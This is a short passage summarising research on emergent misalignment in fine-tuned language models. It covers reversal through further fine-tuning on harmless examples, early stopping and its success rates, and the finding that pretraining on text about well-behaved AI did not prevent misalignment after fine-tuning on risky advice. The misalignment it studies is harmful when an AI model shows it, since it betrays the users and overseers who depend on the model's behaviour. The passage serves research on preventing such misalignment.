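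Emergent misalignment may be fairly easy to prevent or reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, further fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early prevented it and kept an average of 93% of the performance on that task, but with medical data, stopping early worked in only 67% of cases. Better pretraining data may not prevent it by itself. O'Brien, who worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI didn't reduce the misalignment from later fine-tuning on risky advice.
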